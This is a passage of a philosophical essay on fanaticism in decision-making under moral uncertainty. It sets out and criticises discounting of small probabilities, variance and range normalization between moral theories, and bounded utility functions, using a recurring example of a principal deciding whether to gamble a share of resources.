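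He then argues, without assuming expected value theory, that every alternative is harder to believe. One argument starts from the principle that doubling all the values in two gambles should not change which is better. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept an absurd sensitivity to probability. In the second case, however small a gap we choose, there are two probabilities that close together for which an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than an imperceptible benefit at the higher one.

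Another argument starts from uncertainty about the past. Suppose a donor thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit is no better than saving one life for sure. She evaluates outcomes by the total value in all of history, and she is uncertain of that total partly because she does not know how much value ancient Egypt contained, though she cannot affect it. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble gives her at least as good a chance as the sure option of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. The gamble is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle much weaker than expected value theory. When her uncertainty covers millions of lives, saving one life barely changes her chance of reaching a particular total, whereas the gamble would lift her past it one time in a million.

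Whether she should gamble therefore depends on how unsure she is about the distant past. Wilkinson also considers uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have much left to discover. The donor could spend years resolving this uncertainty, and she knows that whatever she found, she would conclude that the gamble is no better than the sure option. Yet until she does the research, she has to rank the gamble higher. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

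These are strong arguments for a person who already thinks that value adds up across lives without limit, as Wilkinson assumes. In the running example, they support taking long odds for what matters according to L. They do not settle how a principal who thinks L is probably false should weigh it against S, because value does not add up this way according to S.

One of Wilkinson's replies also works less well for moral theories. Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so it is little comfort that a long shot would pay off on average over many lives. Wilkinson answers that the value of the world depends on countless decisions by different people, and if all of them maximize expected value, even the long shots will eventually pay off. That is true when the gambles succeed or fail independently. But suppose a million principals each stake their share because they have a one-in-a-million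 credence in L. If S is true, it is true for all of them, and none of them has gained anything. Some factual questions have the same structure, such as whether the universe permits the computations that Wilkinson's donor hopes for, but uncertainty between moral theories always has it.

### Ignoring very small credences

One proposal for avoiding fanaticism is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Monton calls it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Applied to MEC, it would exclude every theory in which the principal's credence is below the threshold.

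The verdict then depends on how finely she divides the theories. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and she has 5% credence in L. If she distinguishes a hundred equally likely versions of L with slightly different values of K, she has 0.05% credence in each and has to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same problem for factual uncertainty. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but the probability of each precise way those years might go is far below it.

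A threshold also makes the break-even probability jump suddenly. With K at 1,000,000 and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a principal whose credence in L is just above the threshold has a break-even probability of about 11%. If her credence falls just below it, only S counts and her break-even probability is 100%. It would be strange for such a small loss of confidence to turn someone who will gamble at almost fair odds into someone who will accept no risk of losing everything.

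She also loses good reasons to choose between options that are equal on the remaining theories. If she ignores L entirely, she has to be indifferent between keeping her share and staking half of it, although staking half is better on L and no worse on S. She could use L to break ties, but then the slightest disadvantage on S would outweigh any advantage on L.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a more careful version that they call tail discounting. It discounts the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, rather than each unlikely outcome separately, and uses those ends only to break ties. This deals with the problem of fine division, but they think it leads to an especially extreme form of timidity. Baker lists further objections to discounting, including that it makes a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near certainty of winning a penny equivalent to a free penny, and that some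 versions produce circular preferences or let a trader extract money from the agent.

Nicholas Smith defends discounting by arguing that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a reasonable rule must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that an outcome with probability zero can be ignored, so he concludes that it should also be permissible to ignore one whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of its own, which would permit ignoring probabilities up to twice the original margin, then three times, and eventually all of them. Smith's point about precision may still justify not thinking about every remote possibility, but it does not show that a possibility someone has thought about, and whose stakes she knows to be enormous, should count for nothing.

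### Ignoring theories known to be false

Knowledge-first decision theory lets a person ignore possibilities she knows to be false, even if she gives them positive probability. A victim of Pascal's Mugging presumably knows that the mugger has no godlike powers, so she can keep her wallet. To protect MEC in the same way, the principal would have to know that every theory with fanatical stakes is false.

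Baker argues that she does not know this, and gives three kinds of example. The first is absolutist theories such as Doug's. The second is longtermism, the view that many present choices have extremely high stakes because they affect countless future people. Longtermism arguably follows from total welfarist consequentialism, which, for all anyone knows, may be true. The third is amplified versions of ordinary theories.

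The second example is the most relevant to the principal's case. To leave out L, she would have to know that additional happy lives eventually stop adding value. Philosophers who have spent careers on population ethics disagree about this, so she could hardly claim to know it. Outlandish claims about muggers are easier to dismiss because, unlike the Total View, they fit badly with everything else people know about the world.

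Baker argues that judgments about borderline amplified theories are too unreliable to count as knowledge. This argument rests on Timothy Williamson's idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. If there are exactly 50 people in a hall and someone judges at a glance that there are at least 50, she is right but does not know it, because she would probably have judged the same if there had been 49.

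This argument applies only to theories near the threshold for fanaticism. A person who glances at a hall of five hundred people knows there are at least fifty, and the principal might similarly know that nothing matters a trillion times more than she had thought. That knowledge could limit how far amplified theories raise the stakes, but she would still have to include the theories closer to the threshold, whose stakes are by definition high enough to swamp the others.

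### Uncertainty about fanaticism itself

The principal may also be unsure whether fanaticism is correct. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this doubt does not moderate her choices if she handles uncertainty about value by maximizing expected utility, because any credence in recklessness then makes her reckless. They regard this as a serious puzzle for people who favor that approach.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, draws the bolder conclusion that people who are unsure should mostly act like fanatics. The argument, published in December 2025, starts with someone who gives a 50% chance to value having an upper bound and compares three prizes:

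- **A** pays 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- **B** pays 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- **C** gives a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

B seems better than A because it is equally likely to yield value and would yield far more. C is better than B if we assume that, when value is unbounded, any chance of an infinite amount beats a finite amount. By transitivity, C is better than A. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to views that ignore small risks and to people who give fanaticism only a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right. To resist the argument, they would have to give up transitivity or prefer A to B.

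In a comment on the essay, Michael O'Connor objects that people cannot count value like apples, and that even if they could, there is no reason to think different theories measure it on a common scale. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument does not require common units, because it is enough to judge that some outcome on an unbounded view is better than another outcome on a bounded view.

This answer weakens the assumption without removing it, since such a judgment is itself an intertheoretic comparison. B yields 200,000 times as many units as A, so at equal credence B is better only if a unit on the unbounded view counts for more than 1/200,000 of a unit on the bounded one. Someone who uses MEC with a fixed common scale will find it hard to deny that B is better once its value is large enough. Someone who rejects fixed comparisons between theories has no reason to accept the first step.

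### What accepting the result would involve

Baker argues that if MEC is correct and fanatical, finding out which high-stakes theories are most plausible becomes an urgent priority. Since infinite stakes outweigh finite ones, the search would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, and people would then have to live by whichever infinite-stakes theory seemed most plausible. He grants that this does not prove MEC false. But several rival approaches to moral uncertainty avoid this consequence, and he thinks this makes them more plausible overall.

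The objection is much weaker when the stakes are large but finite and the credence is not tiny. If K is 10,000 and the principal has 10% credence in L, it would be odd to call her a fanatic for giving a lot of weight to a serious moral theory on which ten thousand times as much is at stake. Buying insurance against a 10% risk of ruin isn't fanatical either. But MEC applies the same formula at 10% credence and at one in a billion, so it has no point at which sensible attention to stakes turns into fanaticism.

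In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) responds to the devil's deals by denying that a formal rule has to apply everywhere. He argues that people managed without decision theory for most of history, and that they can set it aside without being irrational if it leads to paradox when values are huge. This answer is appealing for the devil's deals, which nobody will ever be offered. It is less helpful to the principal, who still has to choose and would need another way to decide, along with some idea of when values become too large for the rule.

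### Do non-fanatical rules have to leave some cases out?

Some rules avoid fanaticism about moral theories. My Favorite Theory ignores how large a theory's stakes are, and statistical rescaling limits how much they can count, but this means ignoring some differences in stakes that seem important. Philosophers dispute whether these rules escape the trilemma or just give no verdict in the cases that cause it. A rule satisfies universal domain if it gives a verdict for every possible set of options, whatever theories the principal has credence in.

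Variance normalization, which rescales theories so that their values have equal variance across the options, does not satisfy this condition in its standard form. Baker points out that it works only when there are finitely many options. With an endless list of ever larger prizes, a linear theory's values may have no finite variance. Matching the gap between the best and worst options has a similar problem, because the list has no best option. A defender can reply that nobody chooses from an endless list. The principal in the running example has three options, and the rescaling gives a definite answer for those.

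For finite sets of options, rescaling has a different problem. Adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose the principal has 51% credence that value is unbounded. If prizes A and B are the only options, rescaling makes the two theories' stakes equal, and B beats A by 51 to 49. Now add a version of C with a finite prize so large that B's 10 billion units are negligible beside its expected value. After rescaling, C has almost all the value on the unbounded theory. The scores are about 51 for C, 49 for A and nearly zero for B, so A now ranks above B although neither prize has changed.

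This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not reverse the order of the first two. This is also where such a rule can resist the argument from December 2025, because B is no longer better than A when C is available. A principal who adopts the rule can stop an enormous prize from deciding the matter at low credence, but her ranking of two gambles over control may depend on which other gambles are available.

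## What changes if every theory is given equal variance?

Variance normalization gives MEC a common scale by calculation instead of by comparing what the theories mean. The variance of a theory's values measures how widely they spread around their average, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference set, which is a list of options or outcomes, and give each item a weight so that the weights add up to 1.
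2. For each theory, find the weighted average μ of its values over the reference set, and then the standard deviation σ = √(Σⱼ wⱼ(CW(j) − μ)²), where wⱼ is the weight of item j.
3. Divide each theory's values by its own σ.
4. Apply MEC to the results, picking the option with the highest Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)/σᵢ.

If a theory ranks everything equally, its σ is zero and its values stay as they are, since they can't affect the choice anyway.

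In the running example, the third step cancels the stakes ratio K, because it divides the linear theory L's values by their standard deviation, which is K times that of the shares. A principal who thinks K is a million therefore gets the same scale as one who thinks it is ten. The new stakes ratio, K′, is the standard deviation of the satiable theory S's values divided by the standard deviation of the shares. The earlier formulas still hold with K′ in place of K, so a 20% chance of everything beats a sure 10% share when the odds on L against S exceed 8/K′.

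Range normalization follows the same steps but divides by the gap between the best and worst items.

### Lockhart's rule and Sepielli's objection

Ted Lockhart proposed the range version in 2000 and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each decision, every theory's best option gets the same maximum score, and every theory's worst option gets the same minimum score. He compared this to an election that counts all votes equally, however strongly the voters feel.

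Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalize the gap between the average option and the best one. Amartya Sen had earlier objected in a similar way to using the same rule to compare people's utilities. Sepielli also pointed out that the rule gives no answer when a theory has no best or worst option, and that fairness is an odd reason for it, because theories, unlike voters, can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory, the scale should presumably reflect that.

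MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, try to answer the charge of arbitrariness. They start from a principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the principal does. In one of their examples, which compares total and average utilitarianism, either choice of scale seems to favor one theory. If the stakes are set equal for the two theories in a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice. If they are set equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism does.

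Giving theories equal say rules out some of the alternatives that made Lockhart's choice look arbitrary. Suppose that on one theory most options are about equally good and a few are terrible, while on its mirror image most are about equally bad and a few are wonderful. Every difference between options is the same size on both theories, so at equal credence neither should outweigh the other. But the gap between average and best value is small on the first theory and large on its mirror image, so equalizing that gap gives the first much more influence. Equalizing the gap between average and worst gives the mirror image much more.

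Range normalization treats these two theories alike, but it fails in another case. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden, with almost no differences within each group. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. With equal ranges, lying is as bad on absolutism as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on utilitarianism, so under MEC she should not lie. The same would hold if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Equal variance reduces the problem, because a theory that places nearly all options at one of two extremes has a large variance relative to its range.

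### Two ways to measure a theory's say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer two formal arguments for variance, one of them geometric. With two options, A and B, a theory can be plotted as a point, with the value it gives A on the horizontal axis and the value it gives B on the vertical axis. A theory that values A and B equally lies on the diagonal and cannot affect the choice. The three propose measuring a theory's influence by its distance from that line. A theory that gives A −4 and B 1 is about 3.5 units away, while one that gives them 3 and 4 is about 0.7 units away. With n options, the distance is the standard deviation of the theory's values times the square root of n, so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

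The result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If the distance between two theories is instead the largest difference between them on any single option, the same argument leads to range normalization, and if it is the sum of the differences, to equalizing the average distance from the median option. The article favors straight-line distance because it treats every direction alike, but concedes that this is not obviously the right measure.

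The other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how a person's credence is divided among theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference between their values on that theory. If the ranking reverses, the improvement by that theory's values equals the same difference. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and the average squared difference over all pairs of options is proportional to the theory's variance. Giving every theory the same expected improvement therefore means giving them all the same variance.

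If only the chance of changing the decision mattered, the argument would favor equalizing the average difference between options instead. The authors think the size of the improvement should also count, because under utilitarianism it matters far more to make the right decision about a million deaths than about a pinprick.

Variance is the only one of these measures that both arguments support, and the authors tentatively conclude that it is the best statistical method. This is a good answer to Sepielli's complaint that nobody could have a reason to choose one statistic over another, but it doesn't answer his question about why theories should have equal say. The authors say they are only comparing statistical methods with each other, and they disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

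### The reference set decides the gamble

In the running example, the choice of reference set matters more than the choice between variance and range. The simplest reference set contains two equally weighted options: keeping the 10% share or taking a chance q of getting everything. Their values differ by (q − 0.1)K on L and by 1 − q on S. With only two options, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into 2. The gamble is therefore favored only if the principal's credence in L is above 50%, for any q between 10% and 100%.

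At 51% credence in L, she gives up her share for a 10.1% chance of everything, but at 49% she refuses even a 99.9% chance. The odds have no effect because K′ equals (1 − q)/(q − 0.1), which offsets any change in q. The rule has become a vote weighted by credence. It no longer lets a large loss on one theory outweigh a small gain on another, which was the idea behind MEC.

A reference set made of outcomes restores some sensitivity to the odds. If the set gives equal weight to holding nothing, holding 10% and holding everything, the standard deviation is about 0.450K on L and 0.471 on S, so K′ is about 1.05. For a 20% chance of everything, the gain on L is 0.1K/0.450K, or 0.222, and the loss on S is 0.8/0.471, or 1.697. To take the gamble, the principal needs odds of about 7.6 to 1 on L, or a credence of about 88%.

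If the reference set is instead spread evenly over every share from 0 to 100%, the standard deviation is 0.289K on L but only 0.127 on S, because every share above 5% has the same value on S. K′ falls to 0.44, and the credence she needs rises to about 95%.

| Method and reference set | K′ | Credence in L needed to take a 20% chance of everything | Break-even probability at 1% credence in L | Break-even probability at 90% credence in L |
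|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance, the two options | 8 for this gamble | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Equal variance, three outcomes | 1.05 | 88% | 99.1% | 18.6% |
| Equal variance, all shares evenly | 0.44 | 95% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Equal range, nothing to everything | 1 | 89% | 99.1% | 19% |

All four methods stop L from dominating at low credence. With 1% credence in L and K at 1,000,000, plain MEC would have the principal accept a 10.01% chance of everything, while with equal ranges she would need a 99.1% chance. But with 70% credence in L, a principal facing the same gamble with the same moral beliefs stakes her whole share on a 20% chance of everything under the first method in the table and keeps her share under the other three.

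Oddly, equal variance gives S more influence over whether the principal risks everything when S is easier to satisfy, even though the gamble's payoffs on S don't change. S has a low standard deviation over evenly spread shares because it distinguishes between few of them, and dividing by that standard deviation magnifies the distinctions that remain. If a 1% share were enough on S, instead of 5%, K′ would fall to 0.20 and the principal would need almost 98% credence in L. Equal ranges avoid this because the gap between nothing and everything on S stays the same.

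### The options at hand or all possible options

The narrow version of the method normalizes over the options in the current decision, and the broad version normalizes across all the decisions a person might face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad version. In a book published the same year, MacAskill and colleagues, who include two of those three authors, tentatively prefer the narrow one.

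One argument against the narrow version is that it can go in circles. The article gives an example with three options and three theories:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.4) | Theory 2 (credence 0.3) | Theory 3 (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method adds up the credence in the theories that favor each option. B beats A with 70% of the credence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%.

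The narrow version also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives in the running example. Over the principal's three options, K′ is about 9.2, and staking everything is best only if her credence in L is above 61%. At 55%, she stakes half. If keeping the whole share becomes impossible, the threshold drops to 50% and she stakes everything, even though she was not going to keep the whole share anyway.

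MacAskill and colleagues accept this inconsistency. They argue that it would be a serious problem in an election, where voters could exploit it by lying about their preferences, but that theories cannot lie. They also doubt that someone with circular preferences must lose money to a trader who charges her for each step around the circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, disputes the last point, arguing that even a little reasoning backward from the end of the trades defeats their defense.

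The main attraction of the narrow version is that people can use it. To apply the broad version, the principal would have to know roughly where her options fall among all possible options. The article replies that it offers a standard for correct choice, and that practical guidance is a separate question. It adds that only the broad version allows a particular decision to matter more on one theory than on another. Lying may matter a lot on Kantian ethics and very little on utilitarianism, but a narrow method gives the two theories equal variance even when the only choice is whether to lie.

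### Weights, duplicates and infinite variance

Both versions need weights, because without them the result depends on how finely someone divides the options. Suppose the principal can keep her 10% share in any of a hundred identical vaults. If each vault counts as a separate option, the credence in L needed to stake everything rises from 61% to about 67%. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its weight. The hundred vaults together then count as much as one option, and the threshold returns to 61%.

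Gustafsson replies that this does not help when a new option is just as good as an existing one on every theory. If the principal has one vault and gains access to a second, equally good one, the two together may receive more weight than the first did alone. The variances can then change, although she has gained nothing that matters on any theory.

For the broad version, the article takes the weights from the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before learning anything about the world. It uses those probabilities to equalize each theory's average variance across the decisions she might face. Her current probabilities would be easier to find, but they change as she learns and acts, so the scale would keep changing too. She might then make a choice knowing that she would regret it once she had made it. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends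 on probabilities she started with. He also cites the economist Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and his co-authors never justify their weighting and add it only because their method needs it.

Weights also make it possible to include infinitely many options. If an endless list of prizes has weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a linear theory values the prizes at 1, 2, 3 and so on, the average and the variance are both 2. MacAskill and colleagues count the ability to handle infinitely many options as an advantage over range normalization. But the variance is finite only if the weights fall fast enough relative to the growth in the prizes' values. With the same weights, if each prize is worth one and a half times the one before, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, and if each is worth twice the one before, the average is infinite too.

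If a theory's variance is infinite, there is no finite standard deviation to divide by. Cutting the list off at some point makes the standard deviation finite, but it grows without limit as the list gets longer. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between ordinary options toward zero, so the linear theory loses its influence over ordinary choices because so much could be at stake on it.

A finite reference set can have nearly the same effect. Suppose the three outcomes in the running example are joined by a fourth, in which the principal controls a thousand times as many resources as the actual future contains. If this outcome has a weight of 1% and the others 33% each, the credence in L needed to take a 20% chance of everything rises from 88% to 99.94%. If she faced the same gamble over the thousandfold resources, a credence of 63% would be enough. A defender of the broad version could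 say that this is how equal say should work, with L having the most influence where it has the most at stake. But the principal may never face the larger gamble, and its mere possibility would still determine her choice in the one she does face.

### Ignoring real differences in stakes

Baker objects that normalization protects MEC from fanaticism by removing differences in stakes that matter. He imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's view in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that people in rich countries have very demanding duties to help the poor. The other is Dudeism, a religion modeled on the main character of *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and complicated and people should take it easy. It seems obvious that she should put much more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling. Yet equal variance gives Dudeism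 as much weight as Singer's view, so if her only options are to help or to go bowling, they tie.

A broad reference set would help only if some other decisions were very important according to Dudeism. If nothing is very important according to Dudeism, as its teaching suggests, dividing by its small standard deviation will inflate the differences in choiceworthiness it assigns in every decision.

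MacAskill and colleagues can reply that equal variance is only their fallback for incomparable theories. If everyone can see that more is at stake on Singer's view, then the theories are comparable and the principal should use the real comparison. In fact the book argues at length that no statistical method can describe how comparable theories relate. Take two versions of utilitarianism that agree about humans, only one of which also counts animals:

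| | Humans only | All sentient creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

The natural comparison is that human lives matter equally on both theories. Giving the theories equal ranges would reduce the value of the hundred humans on the second theory to 20, and giving them equal variance over these three outcomes would reduce it to about 22. Either way, someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter much less than she had thought.

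Another of their examples is Meursault, who reads nihilist literature and gradually stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, then of his own happiness. He naturally thinks that less and less is at stake. On a statistical scale, whatever he still values must become more important each time he gives something up, until he gives up the last thing and all value disappears at once.

Restricting equal variance to incomparable theories resolves the Dudeism case but removes most of the protection against fanaticism. L and S may well be comparable through the well-being of people alive now, the comparison that gave a K of about 10,000 for a million-year future. If they are, the principal has to use K = 10,000, because setting the ratio to about 1 would mean that the same people's well-being matters ten thousand times more if S is true than if L is. L then dominates as before.

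She could instead apply equal variance even to theories she thinks are comparable, purely to stop unlikely theories with high stakes from controlling her choices. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* mentions this as a possible use of the method. Baker's objection applies fully here, because she would be disregarding a difference in stakes that she believes is real. His objection is weaker for someone who thinks L and S are incomparable, since his intuition about Singer and Dudeism already assumes a comparison.

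### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson has an objection that does not assume any comparison between theories. A person has 50% credence in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. She is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, and she doesn't yet know which. (Gustafsson allows any rise of less than 25 percentage points.) The choice she will face depends on which theory the argument favors:

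| | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| If the argument favors T₁: go up | 5 | 1 |
| If the argument favors T₁: go down | 4 | 4 |
| If the argument favors T₂: go up | 1 | 5 |
| If the argument favors T₂: go down | 4 | 4 |

Each choice has only two options, so under narrow variance normalization she should follow the more likely theory, which means going up both times. If T₁ is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, so the expected value of this plan on T₁ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on T₂. Going down both times would give her 4 on either theory. She can know before reading the argument that the method will lead her to the worse plan, whichever theory is true.

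Gustafsson gives a second version because it may seem contrived that the stakes depend on which argument she reads. In this version, the stakes depend on a separate random event that is equally likely to go either way. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the random event determines which is which. Under narrow normalization, she should go up only when the 7 is on the theory she now finds more likely. The expected value of this plan is 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

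The same thing can happen in a gamble over control. Suppose the principal starts with equal credence in L and S, and a new argument is about to raise one of them to 60%. A coin toss, unconnected with the argument, then decides which of two offers she gets:

- **Offer 1:** a 10% share for sure, or an 11% chance of everything.
- **Offer 2:** a 5% share for sure, or a 99% chance of everything.

In both offers the gamble is better on L and the sure share is better on S. Under narrow normalization, she therefore gambles if the argument favored L and takes the sure share if it favored S, whichever offer she gets. She would do better in expectation on both theories if she took the sure share in Offer 1 and gambled in Offer 2, whichever theory the argument favored. Across the possible arguments and offers, her expected loss from following narrow normalization instead is 0.185K on L and 0.175 on S,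 because she gives up large gains on one theory for tiny gains on the other.

She could try to avoid this by making a plan before she reads the argument and sticking to it. Gustafsson thinks a conscientious person should not ignore new moral evidence, and he sees no reason why the moment she made the plan should have special authority later. She could also normalize over all the plans available at the start, but her choice would then depend partly on options she can no longer reach, which he also finds implausible.

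A broad reference set is a better answer. Gustafsson shows that MEC avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between theories stays constant, even if the rate is arbitrary. A broad method with fixed weights keeps it constant. For example, with K′ at 0.44, from the evenly spread shares, the principal takes the sure share in Offer 1 and the gamble in Offer 2, whichever theory the argument favors. His remaining objection to the broad version is to its weights, which set K′ and so determine whether 70%, 90% or 99% credence in L is enough for the principal to stake everything on a 20% chance.

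## What changes if the stakes a theory can claim are bounded?

Equal variance removes the stakes ratio K from the calculation altogether. A milder remedy would let a theory's stakes count, but only up to a limit. The limit could go in three different places:

- The principal could refuse to consider any theory on which value is unbounded.
- She could keep all her theories but convert their values into utilities with a function that flattens out as the values grow.
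- She could leave the linear theory L as it is and cap K, so that L never has more than, say, 100 times as much at stake as the satiable theory S.

These proposals are easy to confuse, but they have very different effects on a gamble over control.

### Admitting only bounded theories

Some decision theorists argue that a rational person's utility function must be bounded. If every moral theory were bounded too, and the bounds were low enough, no theory could have astronomical stakes. Baker replies that some theories people take seriously, most obviously total welfarist consequentialism, are not bounded.

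A version of consequentialism on which value approaches a ceiling is just one more theory, so the principal has to divide her credence between it and the original. Suppose she has 1% credence in L, with K at 1,000,000, and then becomes convinced that value almost certainly has a ceiling. She moves 99% of her credence in L to a version on which no outcome is worth more than 100 and a 10% share is already worth practically that much. Her credence in L itself falls to 1 in 10,000, but her break-even probability rises only from 10.009% to 11.7%.

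Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point with the example of someone who wants as many apples as possible to exist and isn't sure whether there can ever be more than 100 trillion. This person should care mostly about the possibility that there is no limit, because there is more to gain in that case. Michael O'Connor objects that nobody has a reason to want an unlimited number of apples. That's true of apples, but a principal with some credence in the Total View thinks she may well have a reason to want an unlimited number of happy lives.

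To exclude unbounded theories, an agent would need an argument that they can't be true. Baker considers one with two premises. The first is that moral theories are all bounded if and only if rational people's utility functions are. This might hold if a moral theory's values are just the utilities that it would be fitting for a person to adopt. The second is that rational people's utility functions are bounded.

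Baker grants the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the second. It seems rational to value some goods, such as happy days of life, linearly and to be risk-neutral about them. He admits that this doesn't settle the dispute, but it makes the second premise uncertain. A person who accepts the first premise and is unsure about the second has to be unsure whether moral theories are bounded, so she still has some credence in unbounded ones. The argument works only for someone certain of both premises.

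### A bounded utility function

The second proposal does not require her to rule out any theory. She takes the choiceworthiness of each option on each theory, converts it into utility with a bounded function U, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Baker calls this rule Maximize Expected Utility, or MEU, and considers it a plausible response to fanaticism. His example is

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

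where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. U is almost a straight line near zero and then levels off, so it never goes above 100 or below −100.

| Choiceworthiness | 5 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5.00 | 9.97 | 76.2 | 96.4 | 100 |

The flattening is meant to represent risk aversion. A person who uses U can agree that an outcome worth 1,000,000 is ten thousand times as good as one worth 100, but she won't accept long odds to get it.

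In Baker's example where the agent has a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, MEC recommends option B because its payoff on that theory is 1,000,000. Under MEU, option A has an expected utility of about 9.97 and B of about 5, so she chooses A. Raising B's payoff wouldn't change her choice, because the fanatical theory can add at most 100 × 0.00001, or 0.001, to B's total. For her to choose B, her credence in the fanatical theory would have to be about 5%.

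MEU also works when the stakes are infinite, if U assigns 100 to plus infinity and −100 to minus infinity. Doug has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, but under MEU he can still tell the lie that saves ten lives. The expected utility of lying is about 0.99 × 9.96 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, compared with zero for not lying. He would refuse to lie only if his credence in absolutism were above about 9%.

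To stop a tiny chance of something terrible from dominating, U also has to flatten out for negative values, which makes the agent seek risk when she faces losses. For example, she prefers a coin toss between losing 1,000 and losing nothing to a certain loss of 100, because the toss has an expected utility of −50 and the certain loss has a utility of −76. She takes the toss even though its expected loss is five times as large.

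Other ways of modeling risk aversion don't limit the stakes. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious person gives less weight to the probability of doing better, for example by squaring it. A 50% chance of 10 units, and otherwise nothing, is then worth 2.5 to her instead of 5. Baker points out that a small probability is still positive after squaring, so a theory with large enough stakes still dominates. In the running example, a principal who squares probabilities and has 1% credence in L, with K at 1,000,000, has a break-even probability of about 33%. That is more cautious than the 10.009% under MEC, but L still dominates, since her break-even probability would be almost the same, 32%, if she were certain of L.

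### Large differences that the bound hides

Baker has two objections to MEU. The first is that a bound can hide large differences in stakes. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in one theory and 51% in another:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.49) | Theory 2 (credence 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100,000 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 10,000 |

Ten times as much is at stake on theory 1 as on theory 2, and the credences are nearly equal, so it seems clear that she should choose A. Under MEC, A wins by 49,000 to 5,100. But U turns both 100,000 and 10,000 into about 100, so under MEU, B wins by 51 to 49.

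A different function would fix this case. If U leveled off at 10,000 instead of 100, A would win by about 4,900 to 3,900, and the agent would still resist the fanatical theory in the earlier example. But if every number in the table were a hundred times larger, both payoffs would be close to the new limit, and B would win again. Baker acknowledges that choosing another function can reverse any particular verdict, but says the general problem remains. This problem is a version of the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe, and MacAskill and colleagues are skeptical of bounds for the same reason.

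How serious this is depends on how often real choices have such high stakes on more than one theory. The principal's choice isn't one of them, because S has only 1 unit at stake. But in choices about the long-term future, the stakes on both the Total View and an asymmetric view that gives extra weight to suffering, for example, could be far above any bound low enough to prevent fanaticism. MEU would then come close to a vote by credence, as equal variance does when there are only two options.

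### Doubts about the rule itself

The other objection from Baker starts from the reasons for taking moral uncertainty seriously in the first place. If a person shouldn't be certain which moral theory is true, she presumably shouldn't be certain that risk aversion is the right attitude toward choiceworthiness, or that she has the right degree of it. She is then unsure whether to follow MEC or MEU. In the example with the fanatical theory, the two rules score her options like this:

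| | Score under MEC | Score under MEU |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 9.97 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

Suppose she handles this uncertainty by averaging again, weighting each rule's scores by her credence in the rule. With the current payoffs, she needs about 50% credence in MEC to choose B. If B's payoff on the fanatical theory rises from a million to a billion, B's score under MEC rises to about 10,005 while its score under MEU stays at 5, so a credence of 0.05% in MEC is enough. With an infinite payoff, any positive credence is enough. With the bound, the swamping occurs among the rules for choosing between moral theories instead of among the theories themselves.

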